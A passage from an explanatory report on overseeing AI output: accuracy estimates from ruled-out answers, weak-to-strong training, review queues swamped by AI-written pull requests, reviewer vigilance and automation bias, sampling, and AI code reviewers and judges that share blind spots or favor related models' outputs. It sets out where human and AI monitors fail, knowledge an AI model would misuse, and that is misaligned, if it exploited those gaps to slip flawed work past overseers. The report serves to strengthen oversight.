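Let A be the AI's accuracy and r the share of the "no" questions on which the AI chose the ruled-out answer. The AI can choose that answer only when it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A. Its wrong answer then has a 1 in K − 1 chance of being the one ruled out. Therefore

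r = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives A = 1 − (K − 1)r.

With four options and r = 0.10, the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 0.70. Yin and colleagues write the formula as A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2), where q is the share of questions on which the AI avoided the ruled-out answer. With q = 0.90, this also gives 0.70.

Ruling out an answer provides less information than naming the right one, so the method needs more labels. To match the precision of n correct answers, it takes

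n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

ruled-out answers. With four options and 70% accuracy, that is about 3.9 times as many. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it is 71 times as many.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on existing multiple-choice benchmarks. The table compares the accuracy measured with every correct answer to estimates from samples of 300 ruled-out answers, or 120 for GPQA. The last column combines a sample of correct answers with a larger number of ruled-out ones. Accuracies are percentages, and the figures after ± are average standard deviations in percentage points.

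| Benchmark | Options | All correct answers | Ruled-out answers only | Both kinds combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 10 | 78.0 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 4 | 92.7 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 4 | 59.5 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |
| MATH, answered directly | 5 | 44.2 | 48.4 ± 7.7 | 44.9 ± 2.4 |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 5 | 83.9 | 80.4 ± 5.0 | 83.9 ± 1.6 |

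The estimates are close on average, but those based only on ruled-out answers are imprecise. On a set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from, the ruled-out answers gave an estimated accuracy of 10.8%, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, compared with 19.4% from a sample of correct answers.

Yin and colleagues also used the estimates, or the uncorrected share q, to score candidates from two programs that search for better ways to combine several model calls. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on GPQA, MATH and a set of medical abstracts. For each program, they reported results from whichever of the two scores worked better, which may make the method look better than it is.

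Yin and colleagues generated the "no" answers in these experiments from the known correct answers, without asking any real specialists. The experiments therefore tested the arithmetic, not whether experts can reliably rule answers out. Suppose specialists wrongly reject the right answer 10% of the time when it lies in their field, and never accept a wrong one. With four options, an AI that is right 70% of the time would then appear to be right about 64% of the time.

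The method suits cases where people lack the competence to check an AI's answers, as long as each possible answer falls within someone's field. It needs a multiple-choice question, and it estimates how often an AI is right but doesn't identify which of its answers to trust. It wouldn't have caught the dangerous drug trial, because the problem there arose from combining two fields.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

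All these methods try to improve the verdicts that people give. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model could learn the right lesson from poor verdicts. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor:

1. A small model learns a task from correct answers, then labels new examples, making some mistakes.
2. A much larger model trains on those labels.
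3. For comparison, another copy of the large model trains on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of the possible improvement survives the poor supervision:

PGR = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (ceiling − small model).

If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the large model scores 70% after training on the small model's labels, the PGR is 0.5. If the large model copied the small model perfectly, the PGR would be zero.

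On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a training term that encouraged confident predictions. GPT-4 had presumably learned much of what it needed in earlier training, so the labels only had to indicate the task.

No method worked consistently across all tasks. Results were particularly poor on the task closest to RLHF, in which the large model had to learn the preferences used to train ChatGPT's reward model. Burns and colleagues conclude that RLHF in its simple form will probably work badly for models much more capable than people.

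The method depends on the model learning the intended task and not its supervisor's mistakes. Like raters with a shared blind spot, a weak supervisor gets particular kinds of cases wrong. Suppose a company trains a strong model on the junior developer's verdicts on pull requests. The rule "approve safe changes" fits most of those verdicts, but "approve whatever the junior developer would approve" fits all of them, including the mistakes about digital signatures. Training favors the second rule unless the first is much easier for the model to learn.

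Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their experiment may have made success too easy. Future models will probably be good at predicting human judgments, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's mistakes. GPT-4's training data also included many examples of people doing these tasks well, and there may be no such examples for tasks that people can't do.

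*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share of the gap recovered fell steadily as the supervisor lagged further behind the model, which is when people would most need the method. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived mathematical limits on the strong model's accuracy and calibration. It concluded that the weak model must itself be accurate and well calibrated, and that training must stop before the strong model fits the weak labels too closely. It may be hard to know when to stop without correct answers to test against.

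### Learning from easier questions

Instead of giving poor labels to hard questions, people can give correct labels to easy ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase et al., 2024) tested how well models trained this way do on harder questions. The measure is similar to PGR:

supervision gap recovered = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained),

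where all three scores are for hard questions and "untrained" means without any labelled examples. If a model scores 50% without them, 70% after training on hard questions and 66% after training on easy ones, it has recovered 80% of the gap.

Models trained on easy questions typically recovered 70% to 100%. Training on easy questions could even be better when labels for hard ones were more expensive or less reliable. On GPQA, a single expert's labels would have been wrong about a third of the time.

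With correct labels, the model has no supervisor's mistakes to copy, but it could still learn a rule that works only on easy cases. For instance, short programs that pass the obvious tests may nearly always be safe, whereas the payment fix could pass such tests and still be unsafe.

Hase and colleagues found signs that the benefit may shrink when the test questions are much harder than the training ones. They also found that which questions count as hardest depends on how difficulty is measured, and so does the size of the gap between training and test questions. They could test only questions that people had already answered reliably, so good results are encouraging for somewhat harder questions but don't show that the method works on questions that no expert can answer. Some of the models may also have seen the test answers during their original training. Hase and colleagues recommend checking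 this with private questions, or with questions written after the model's training data was collected.

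## What happens to review when there is too much to read?

A reviewer with too much to read can fall behind in throughput, the number of verdicts per day, or in latency, the wait for each verdict. In a simple queue, latency can become a serious problem while throughput still looks sufficient.

### A queue with one reviewer

Suppose pull requests arrive at random times, λ of them on an average day, and one reviewer takes them in order. She can finish 10 a day on average, which gives her 48 minutes for each in an eight-hour day, though some take much longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the mean time from submission to verdict, including the review itself, is

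W = 1/(10 − λ) days.

| Arrivals per day | Share of the day she is busy | Mean time to a verdict | Mean number in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |

Going from 9 to 9.5 arrivals raises throughput by only 6% but doubles latency. This happens because arrivals bunch together. On a quiet morning the reviewer runs out of work, and she can't save the free hour for the afternoon, when five pull requests come in at once. The busier she is, the less spare time she has to catch up after a bunch arrives.

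If more than 10 pull requests arrive a day, the backlog grows without limit. With 12 a day it grows by two a day, so after 20 working days 40 are waiting and a new one takes about four days to reach the front. The team could submit fewer, find more reviewers, or have the reviewer spend less time on each one. Suppose arrivals double from 9 to 18 a day and the team still expects a verdict within a day on average. The reviewer has to work at a rate of 19 a day, which leaves about 25 minutes for each. A flaw that takes 40 minutes to find will usually get through, even though her skill hasn't changed.

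Sharing a queue shortens the wait. Two such reviewers who take 18 arrivals a day from one common queue give a verdict in about 0.53 days on average, while two who each handle their own 9 take a full day. But many projects don't share the work. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on research by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou, who sorted 25,264 pull requests by AI agents from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of cases, a single developer did all the reviewing and fixing. Most of these developers were probably not overloaded, since the median project received one or two agent pull requests in the three months. But small teams with more than 30 mostly worked this way too, so working alone seems to be a habit that projects keep when the volume rises.

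### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the company put no limit on their use of the tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Its main estimate is that AI, at the levels of use reached in April 2026, had raised a developer's output by about 46%. The unadjusted average doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3.

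The total number of pull requests grew even more, because more people were submitting them, and review did not keep up:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
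| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also roughly tripled. For every 100 pull requests the company handled at the start, about 11 had no human review. Later it handled about 310 in the same amount of time, and roughly 99 of those had no human review.

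The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. We would expect this if each person had a fixed amount of time for careful review and approved the rest without reading it closely. It isn't proof, because someone can read a change closely and find nothing to say, and an AI reviewer may already have made the comment a person would have made. He et al. also only describe these trends in review. Their before-and-after comparison covers what developers produced, and they studied a single company, so they had no other review process to compare with.

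Review at the company slowed, then became faster overall in early 2026 because fewer changes went through careful human review. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took more than about 66 hours from the first saved change to the end of review, and that cut-off fell in early 2026. For pull requests that got a written human comment, the cut-off rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026.

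He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) did not become a larger share of the total. Developers opened more bug fixes in the week after merging an AI-written change, but they also opened more new features, and the difference between the two increases was only 0.3 percentage points. These measures pick up mistakes that someone notices soon. The weakened signature check in the payment example would not lead to a revert or a bug fix until somebody exploited it.

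He et al. regard the gain in output as an upper bound for the industry, because the company had generous budgets and many new projects, and pushed strongly for AI use.

### Longer reviews at 700 companies

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied many more companies in less detail. According to UA.News' *Study*, they used records of 300 million work events from more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* describes the design as another difference-in-differences analysis, which compares changes at companies that adopted AI tools at different times.

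After companies introduced coding agents, pull requests rose by 23% and lines of code by 30%. Hale (2026) reports in *AI agents are great at writing new code* that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often, and 14% more of the staff took part in reviewing. The rate at which companies finished planned tasks and features did not change significantly.

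The queue helps explain how a modest rise in work could cause such a long delay. With 23% more pull requests and 14% more reviewers, each reviewer has about 8% more to do. If the reviewer in the example goes from 8 arrivals a day to 8.64, the mean time to a verdict rises from 0.5 to about 0.74 days, an increase of 47%. The close match with 49% is partly luck, because it depends on how busy she was to begin with. Some of the real delay must also come from the extra rounds of changes that reviewers requested.

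Comments per pull request rose by 35% in this study, which seems to contradict the thinner reviews that He and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that AI agents wrote 23.3% of all review comments by March 2026. If the 35% includes those, every 100 earlier comments became 135, about 31 from agents and 104 from people, so human commenting would have barely changed. The company that He and colleagues studied also let many changes bypass human review, while the average company in the Harvard sample put more people on reviewing and accepted longer waits.

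Jellyfish, which supplied the data, wrote that code quality didn't seem to be suffering in an earlier version covering 500 companies. If quality held up because reviewers caught more problems before merging, the longer reviews were useful.

### Code written and software released

If review and other human work limit what a team can deliver, a large increase in code should lead to a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today use it privately.

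Developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone) saved 180% more changes to their code and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software. The 180% and the 30% are not quite comparable. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these cannot release software directly. Without those agents, the increase in saved changes is 140%, still far above 30%.

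Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of stages. Each stage combines the output of the one before, X, with human effort, H. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If both have equal weight (a simplification for this example), a stage produces

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

When X and H are both 1, Y is 1. Doubling only X raises Y to 1.21. However much code AI writes, Y cannot exceed about 1.26 unless people also put in more effort or the stage needs less human effort.

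This is weaker evidence about review than the other studies provide, because Demirer and colleagues infer the human bottleneck from shrinking gains and did not time any reviews. Testing, deciding what to build and preparing a launch also take human effort. Demand may be limited too. In four app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

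### Fewer comments per line

Companies rarely publish their review records, but open-source projects do. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 GitHub repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they could detect no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters ending in June 2026. Among changes that a person had reviewed, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use and to 46% for other changes, although some of those probably involved AI that left no trace.

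Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. If reviewers comment at 46% of the old rate on 2.83 times as much code, they write about 1.3 times as many comments as before. For contributors with traceable AI use, whose code grew by 202%, the same calculation gives about 1.1 times as many. The calculation is rough because these figures cover somewhat different sets of changes, but it suggests that reviewers put in at least as much effort as before and that the amount of code grew faster than their effort.

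The share of changes that received any human review stayed near 80% for changes without traceable AI use and was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with it. That gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight the results by contributor, so that people who submit huge numbers of changes no longer dominate them. The lower rate therefore seems to reflect who submitted the changes more than whether AI helped write them. Accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter had the least review. About half of their changes received human review in early 2024, and the share later fell below 30%, or to a median of 40% in repositories that were active throughout.

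Bodkin and colleagues call the drop in comments "suggestive of reduced attention", but it doesn't prove that reviewers understand less. AI may use more lines to do the same job, leaving less to discuss in each line. Reviewers can also ask the agent questions instead of asking the author. Finding out what reviewers understand would require asking them, as in the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

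ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports that agents' pull requests waited more than five times as long for review as other people's. The figure comes from data on 253 organisations from LinearB, which sells software for managing development teams. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written changes waited only about 15% longer for a first human response, after allowing for author, month and size. A likely reason is that nobody may feel responsible for a pull request that an agent submits by itself, while the changes in He and colleagues' study had a human author who could chase a colleague. If so, hiring reviewers won't fix the part of the delay that comes from unclear responsibility.

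The same imbalance appears in office work. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang report hearing from managers at an industry panel that someone with no expertise can use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then needs hours to read and correct. Reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go". These are the managers' impressions, not measurements, but the response they describe is the same as the silent approvals in software.

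### Attention fails before time runs out

Decades of experiments on monitoring and search give reasons to doubt the queue's assumption that a reviewer who has 48 minutes for a pull request uses them well.

Review gets worse when there is too much to read partly because people's vigilance declines over time. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that, although the task hadn't become harder and nobody was hurrying them.

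People also miss more of what they are looking for when they rarely find it. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They could take as long as they liked, but they gave up sooner when tools were rare.

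Experts make the same mistake. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where fewer than one in a hundred patients has cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but 12% when they read the same images in a session where half showed cancer. Their skill and the images were the same, so the difference came from how often they expected to find cancer.

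If a team tests its reviewers by planting flaws in half of the test pull requests, the reviewers will probably do better than they do on an ordinary day, when flaws are rarer. Hiding a few flawed pull requests among the usual work is a fairer test, but collecting enough results takes much longer.

It also means that better AI makes human review less effective. Suppose a model improves until only 10 of every 1,000 outputs are flawed, instead of 500. At the detection rates found in the luggage experiment, reviewers would miss 3 flawed outputs instead of 35, so the final result would be far safer. But they would catch only 70% of the flaws instead of 93%, and a team that still counts on 93% would be too confident in its checks.

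Automation bias makes review less reliable when a machine has already assessed the work. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events, compared with 59% for students whose usually reliable aid failed to mention those events. When the aid made a recommendation that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the researchers had told them that the instruments were always right. A reviewer is in a similar position after seeing that the tests have passed and that an AI reviewer found no problems.

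More time alone won't solve these problems, because people stop looking before their time runs out. Changing what they expect or what is at stake for them may help more. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

None of these experiments involved reading code. A programmer reviewing a pull request has to understand an argument, which is more absorbing than watching a dial, and flaws in code vary more in appearance than tools in a suitcase. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied directly to code review, but the effects were similar in students and practising radiologists, which suggests that programmers are susceptible too.

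### Approving what an agent wants to do

Coding agents may also show the user a permission request, to approve or deny, before they run a command or edit a file. These requests are short, frequent and mostly harmless, and under those conditions people tend to miss the rare harmful one.

Anthropic wrote in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. The company gave this as a reason to have a classifier decide some requests, since people who keep clicking "approve" pay less attention to what they are approving.

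The 93% approval rate doesn't show how careful users are, though. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who stops every dangerous request will have an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points lower than a user who approves them all but otherwise behaves the same way. To tell the two users apart, someone would have to know which requests were dangerous, for instance by planting some.

Many users stop approving each action individually as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from judging every action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looks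 wrong.

That saves a lot of attention, and it may be sensible when mistakes are easy to undo. It works less well for an action that does its damage at once, such as deleting a database, because the user sees the problem only after it has happened. It also relies on the user to keep watching, which people in Mackworth's experiment found hard to do for more than half an hour. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it. A user who has to answer hundreds of requests a day may be in that position even though each request waits for their answer.

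## Which outputs should people check, and what can be left to AI reviewers?

A team that can't read every output carefully has to decide which ones people should read. It can pick outputs at random. It can also use an AI reviewer, a model that checks another model's outputs and either decides on them itself or passes the doubtful ones to a person.

### Checking a random sample

Suppose a model has produced 10,000 outputs, a share p of them are flawed, and people check n of them at random. Each check has a 1 − p chance of landing on a sound output, so the chance of seeing at least one flaw is

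1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of the outputs are flawed, 200 checks have an 87% chance of finding at least one flawed output. If only one output is flawed, the chance is about 2%.

A random sample with no flaws rules out common flaws but not rare ones. If 1.5% of outputs were flawed, 200 checks would find at least one flaw 95% of the time, so a team that finds none can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But a rate of 1.4% would still mean 140 flawed outputs in 10,000. Sampling also removes few flaws. When 100 of 10,000 outputs are flawed, 200 random checks find two of them on average, and the other 98 reach users.

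Sampling is more useful for measurement. The accuracy of an estimate depends on how many outputs are checked and hardly at all on how many there are, so 200 checks are about as informative for ten million outputs as for ten thousand. A team can use a sample to decide whether to accept a batch, to notice that a new model is worse than the old one, or to estimate how much an AI reviewer misses.

The formula assumes that the sample is random. People who check only the shortest pull requests learn only about short ones. The formula also assumes that checkers recognise every flaw they see. If they recognise only a share d of flaws, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − dp)^n. Checkers who recognise half of the flaws would find at least one in 63% of samples instead of 87%. If d is zero, even a large sample will appear to have no flaws.

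When people know which outputs are likely to have serious flaws, they can read more of them. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 are pull requests that touch payments or logins. Reading all 300 covers every flaw in that group, whereas checking 300 outputs at random gives any particular output a 3% chance of being read. The payment fix would be in the group because it changes the signature check. This method works only for dangers that somebody foresaw.

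### Letting an AI reviewer choose

An AI reviewer can read all 10,000 outputs. Suppose 100 are flawed, and the reviewer flags 80% of the flawed outputs and 2% of the sound ones. It then flags 278 outputs, of which 80 are flawed and 198 are sound, and misses 20 flawed ones. If people judge the flagged outputs correctly, they remove 80 of the 100 flawed outputs by reading less than 3% of the total. If they instead read 278 outputs chosen at random, they would remove about three.

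The same reviewer does much worse when flaws are rarer:

| Flawed outputs in 10,000 | Flawed outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Precision | Flawed outputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 190 | 68% | 100 |
| 100 | 80 | 198 | 29% | 20 |
| 10 | 8 | 200 | 4% | 2 |
| 1 | 0.8 on average | 200 | 0.4% | 0.2 on average |

Reducing the number of flawed outputs from 100 to 10 reduces the reading by only a quarter, because most of the flagged outputs are sound. To keep precision (the share of flagged outputs that are flawed) at 29%, the AI reviewer would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2%. The luggage experiment suggests that people miss more flaws when flaws are rare. Reading flagged outputs should therefore keep people more alert than reading unsorted ones if 29% of the flagged outputs are flawed, but it will help less if only 4% are.

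The calculation assumes that the reviewer's 80% recall applies to the flaws that occur in practice. This may not hold if the reviewer resembles the model that wrote the outputs. A coding agent often tests and corrects its own work before submitting it, so the remaining flaws are disproportionately ones it can't recognise, and a similar reviewer may miss them too. Suppose 50 of the 100 flaws come from a shared blind spot, and the reviewer catches 10% of those and 80% of the rest. It then catches 45 flaws and misses 55.

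The people reading the flagged outputs wouldn't know this. They would see fewer flaws than before and might conclude that the author model had improved. To find out, they have to sample the outputs that the reviewer passed. If they check 200 at random, they have a 34% chance of finding at least one flaw if the reviewer missed 20, and a 68% chance if it missed 55. If they check 1,000, they would find about two flaws in the first case and between five and six in the second, so they could begin to tell the two cases apart.

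### How many flaws do AI code reviewers miss?

Real AI reviewers can fall well short of 80% recall. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude models as reviewers of 90 patches, or proposed code changes, that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems reported on GitHub. The researchers classed 55 patches as wrong, nearly all because they failed a stricter set of tests, and 35 as correct.

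The reviewers could read the problem report, read the code and run their own tests, but they couldn't see the official fix or use the internet. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before it answers.

| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low, medium and high effort | Correct patches rejected, out of 35 | Mean cost per review at high effort |
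|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 2, 2, 2 | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 2, 3, 3 | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 2, 7, 4 | $0.01 |

The best setting still accepted 45% of the wrong patches. If 100 of 10,000 patches were wrong, a reviewer with the error rates of Opus at high effort would flag 55 of them along with about 570 correct patches, so 9% of the flagged patches would be wrong. This estimate is rough because the false-alarm rate is based on two patches out of 35 and could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The flaws were also harder to find than average because every patch had already passed one set of tests.

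A reviewer like this is more useful when flaws are common. Shen and colleagues calculate that if 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, the rate among Django patches that pass the ordinary tests, then about 9% of the patches Opus accepts at high effort are wrong. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses an AI reviewer in this way, though the result does little to promote it.

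Moving Opus from low to medium effort caught 11 more wrong patches, but moving from medium to high caught only one more and raised the mean cost by 27%. Opus also reviewed 20 patches a second time at high effort and gave the same verdict on all of them. Twenty is too few to rule out some randomness, but asking the same model again is unlikely to catch many more flaws. Some misses at low effort did look like carelessness. Opus passed 18 patches there without any written reasoning, and six of them were wrong.

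Some of the apparent misses may not be mistakes. Shen and colleagues later had Opus itself judge whether each problem report required the behavior that the stricter test checked. It judged that 32 of the 55 reports did not, and only 6 clearly did. All the models accepted wrong patches least often when the requirement was clear, although six patches are too few for a reliable rate. A better reviewer wouldn't resolve the remaining doubt, which is about whether the patches counted as wrong really were.

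Results on well-known projects may also not apply to a company's private code. Given only the problem reports, Opus reproduced 67% of the new lines in the official fixes, presumably because it had seen many of them in training. This knowledge didn't obviously help it review patches. Opus accepted 71% of the wrong patches when its review appeared to draw on memory of the official fix, and 46% otherwise, but the patches in the first group may have been harder to judge.

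AI tools already review many AI-written code changes. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents and found that at least 248,641 of them, or 8.8%, had received an AI review. In 84% of those cases, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. Many projects therefore use the arrangement in which shared blind spots are most likely, although two copies of one product don't always run on the same underlying model, and people may have reviewed the changes too.

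### Do several AI judges make fewer mistakes?

One remedy for a reviewer's blind spots is to have several different models vote. If nine models were each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 90% of the time. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on a simpler task than code review, which was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people.

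The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, about the same as its best single member (71.8%). With independent mistakes, it should have reached about 94%. Kohli expresses the shortfall as a number of effective votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If φ is 0, nine judges count as nine votes. If it is 1, they count as one. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. Adding more judges like these could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

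When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. A team that had people check only the cases where judges disagreed would have missed all of those errors. Kohli also tried giving better judges more weight, but this closed at most 11% of the gap, even when the weights were based on the correct answers.

The test probably exaggerates how often AI judges are wrong, since people noticeably disagreed on two thirds of its items. But Kohli found nearly the same number of effective votes, 2.0, in a test where judges chose the better of two responses and the panel was right much more often.

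Shared mistakes also explain part of the favoritism that AI judges show. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. A judge marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own, so it accepts errors it shares with the other model and rejects correct answers to questions it got wrong. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

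A judge can also favor outputs from models related to it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites research by Panickssery and others that found AI judges could recognise such outputs and preferred them even when people rated the outputs equally good. Using a judge from a different company should reduce this favoritism, but does less to reduce shared mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same one. In a comparison of 71 models, Kim and colleagues did find an effect of sharing a company, but it added only about two percentage points to the 60%.

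Better models may not solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so passing cases from one kind of judge to the other improved accuracy only slightly.

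High agreement with people can hide these problems. In *EuroExec*, an AI judge's scores correlated better with the human evaluators' scores than the evaluators' scores did with each other. But the AI rated the best models too high and the worst too low, and this exaggerated spread helped produce the strong correlation. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the AI was the better evaluator. A team that wants to rely on an AI grader should look at which cases it gets wrong as well as how often it agrees with people.

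Martin Monperrus argues in an opinion essay that people shouldn't check AI output, because it arrives far faster than anyone can read, and that AI should do both the writing and the reviewing. He is right that people can't keep reading everything, but the evidence on missed flaws and shared errors is a reason to keep checking the AI reviewer. The size of a useful sample doesn't depend on the number of outputs, so people can keep measuring the reviewer's mistakes even when they can't review all the work.

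### Getting more out of each human verdict

During training, a reward model makes human verdicts go further by predicting them for new outputs. In the usual version, it gives every output a score r and predicts that a rater will prefer output A to output B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

When two outputs have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. When one leads by 2 points, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The method assumes that the new outputs resemble the rated ones and that the raters' choices were sound.

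Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, replaces many individual verdicts with written principles:

1. People write a list of principles, for instance that an answer should not help anyone commit a crime.
2. The model answers a question, criticises its answer in light of a principle, and rewrites it. It then trains on the rewritten answers.
3. A model compares pairs of new answers and chooses the one that fits a principle better.
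4. A reward model learns from these choices, and reinforcement learning continues as in RLHF.

In the original work, AI feedback replaced human ratings of answers' harmfulness, while people still rated their helpfulness. A model can apply a page of principles to any number of outputs, and people can read and debate the principles more easily than thousands of ratings. But somebody has to think of the right principle, and the model has to detect when an output breaks it. A rule against weakening security checks would cover the payment fix, but a model that relied on the comment about the gateway might still classify the four lines as following the rule.

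Another way to save human effort is to choose which items people label. In uncertainty sampling, a model trains on some labels, and people then label the items it is least certain about. For a yes-or-no question, those are the items it gives a probability closest to 50%. Mallen and Belrose tried this as part of their experiment on cheap and correct labels. It helped only in a narrow range of budgets. With $257, it raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, which is within the experiment's margin of error, and with $65 or $1,025 it made no difference. People also can't start labelling until the first round of training has finished.

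Uncertainty sampling relies on the model's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. It won't select confident errors, although a correct label might be most valuable there. Lightman and colleagues targeted these errors by having people label wrong solutions that the reward model rated highly. Their method needs another way to identify wrong solutions, such as a known final answer.

Mallen and Belrose also report how accurate the best mix of labels was at each budget, with a cheap label again costing a tenth as much as a correct one:

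| Budget | Accuracy with the best mix | Share of cheap labels in that mix |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | all |
| $65 | 70% | all |
| $257 | 77% | about 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | about 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | none |

These figures are averages over three sets of questions. At a ratio of nine to one, $257 buys about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones. The first labels mostly show the model what the task is, and cheap ones do this well enough. After that, more cheap labels add little, and correct ones are worth their higher price. Including two labelled examples with each question raised accuracy further at some budgets, to 75% at $65 and 84% at $1,025, and whether those two labels were correct made little difference.

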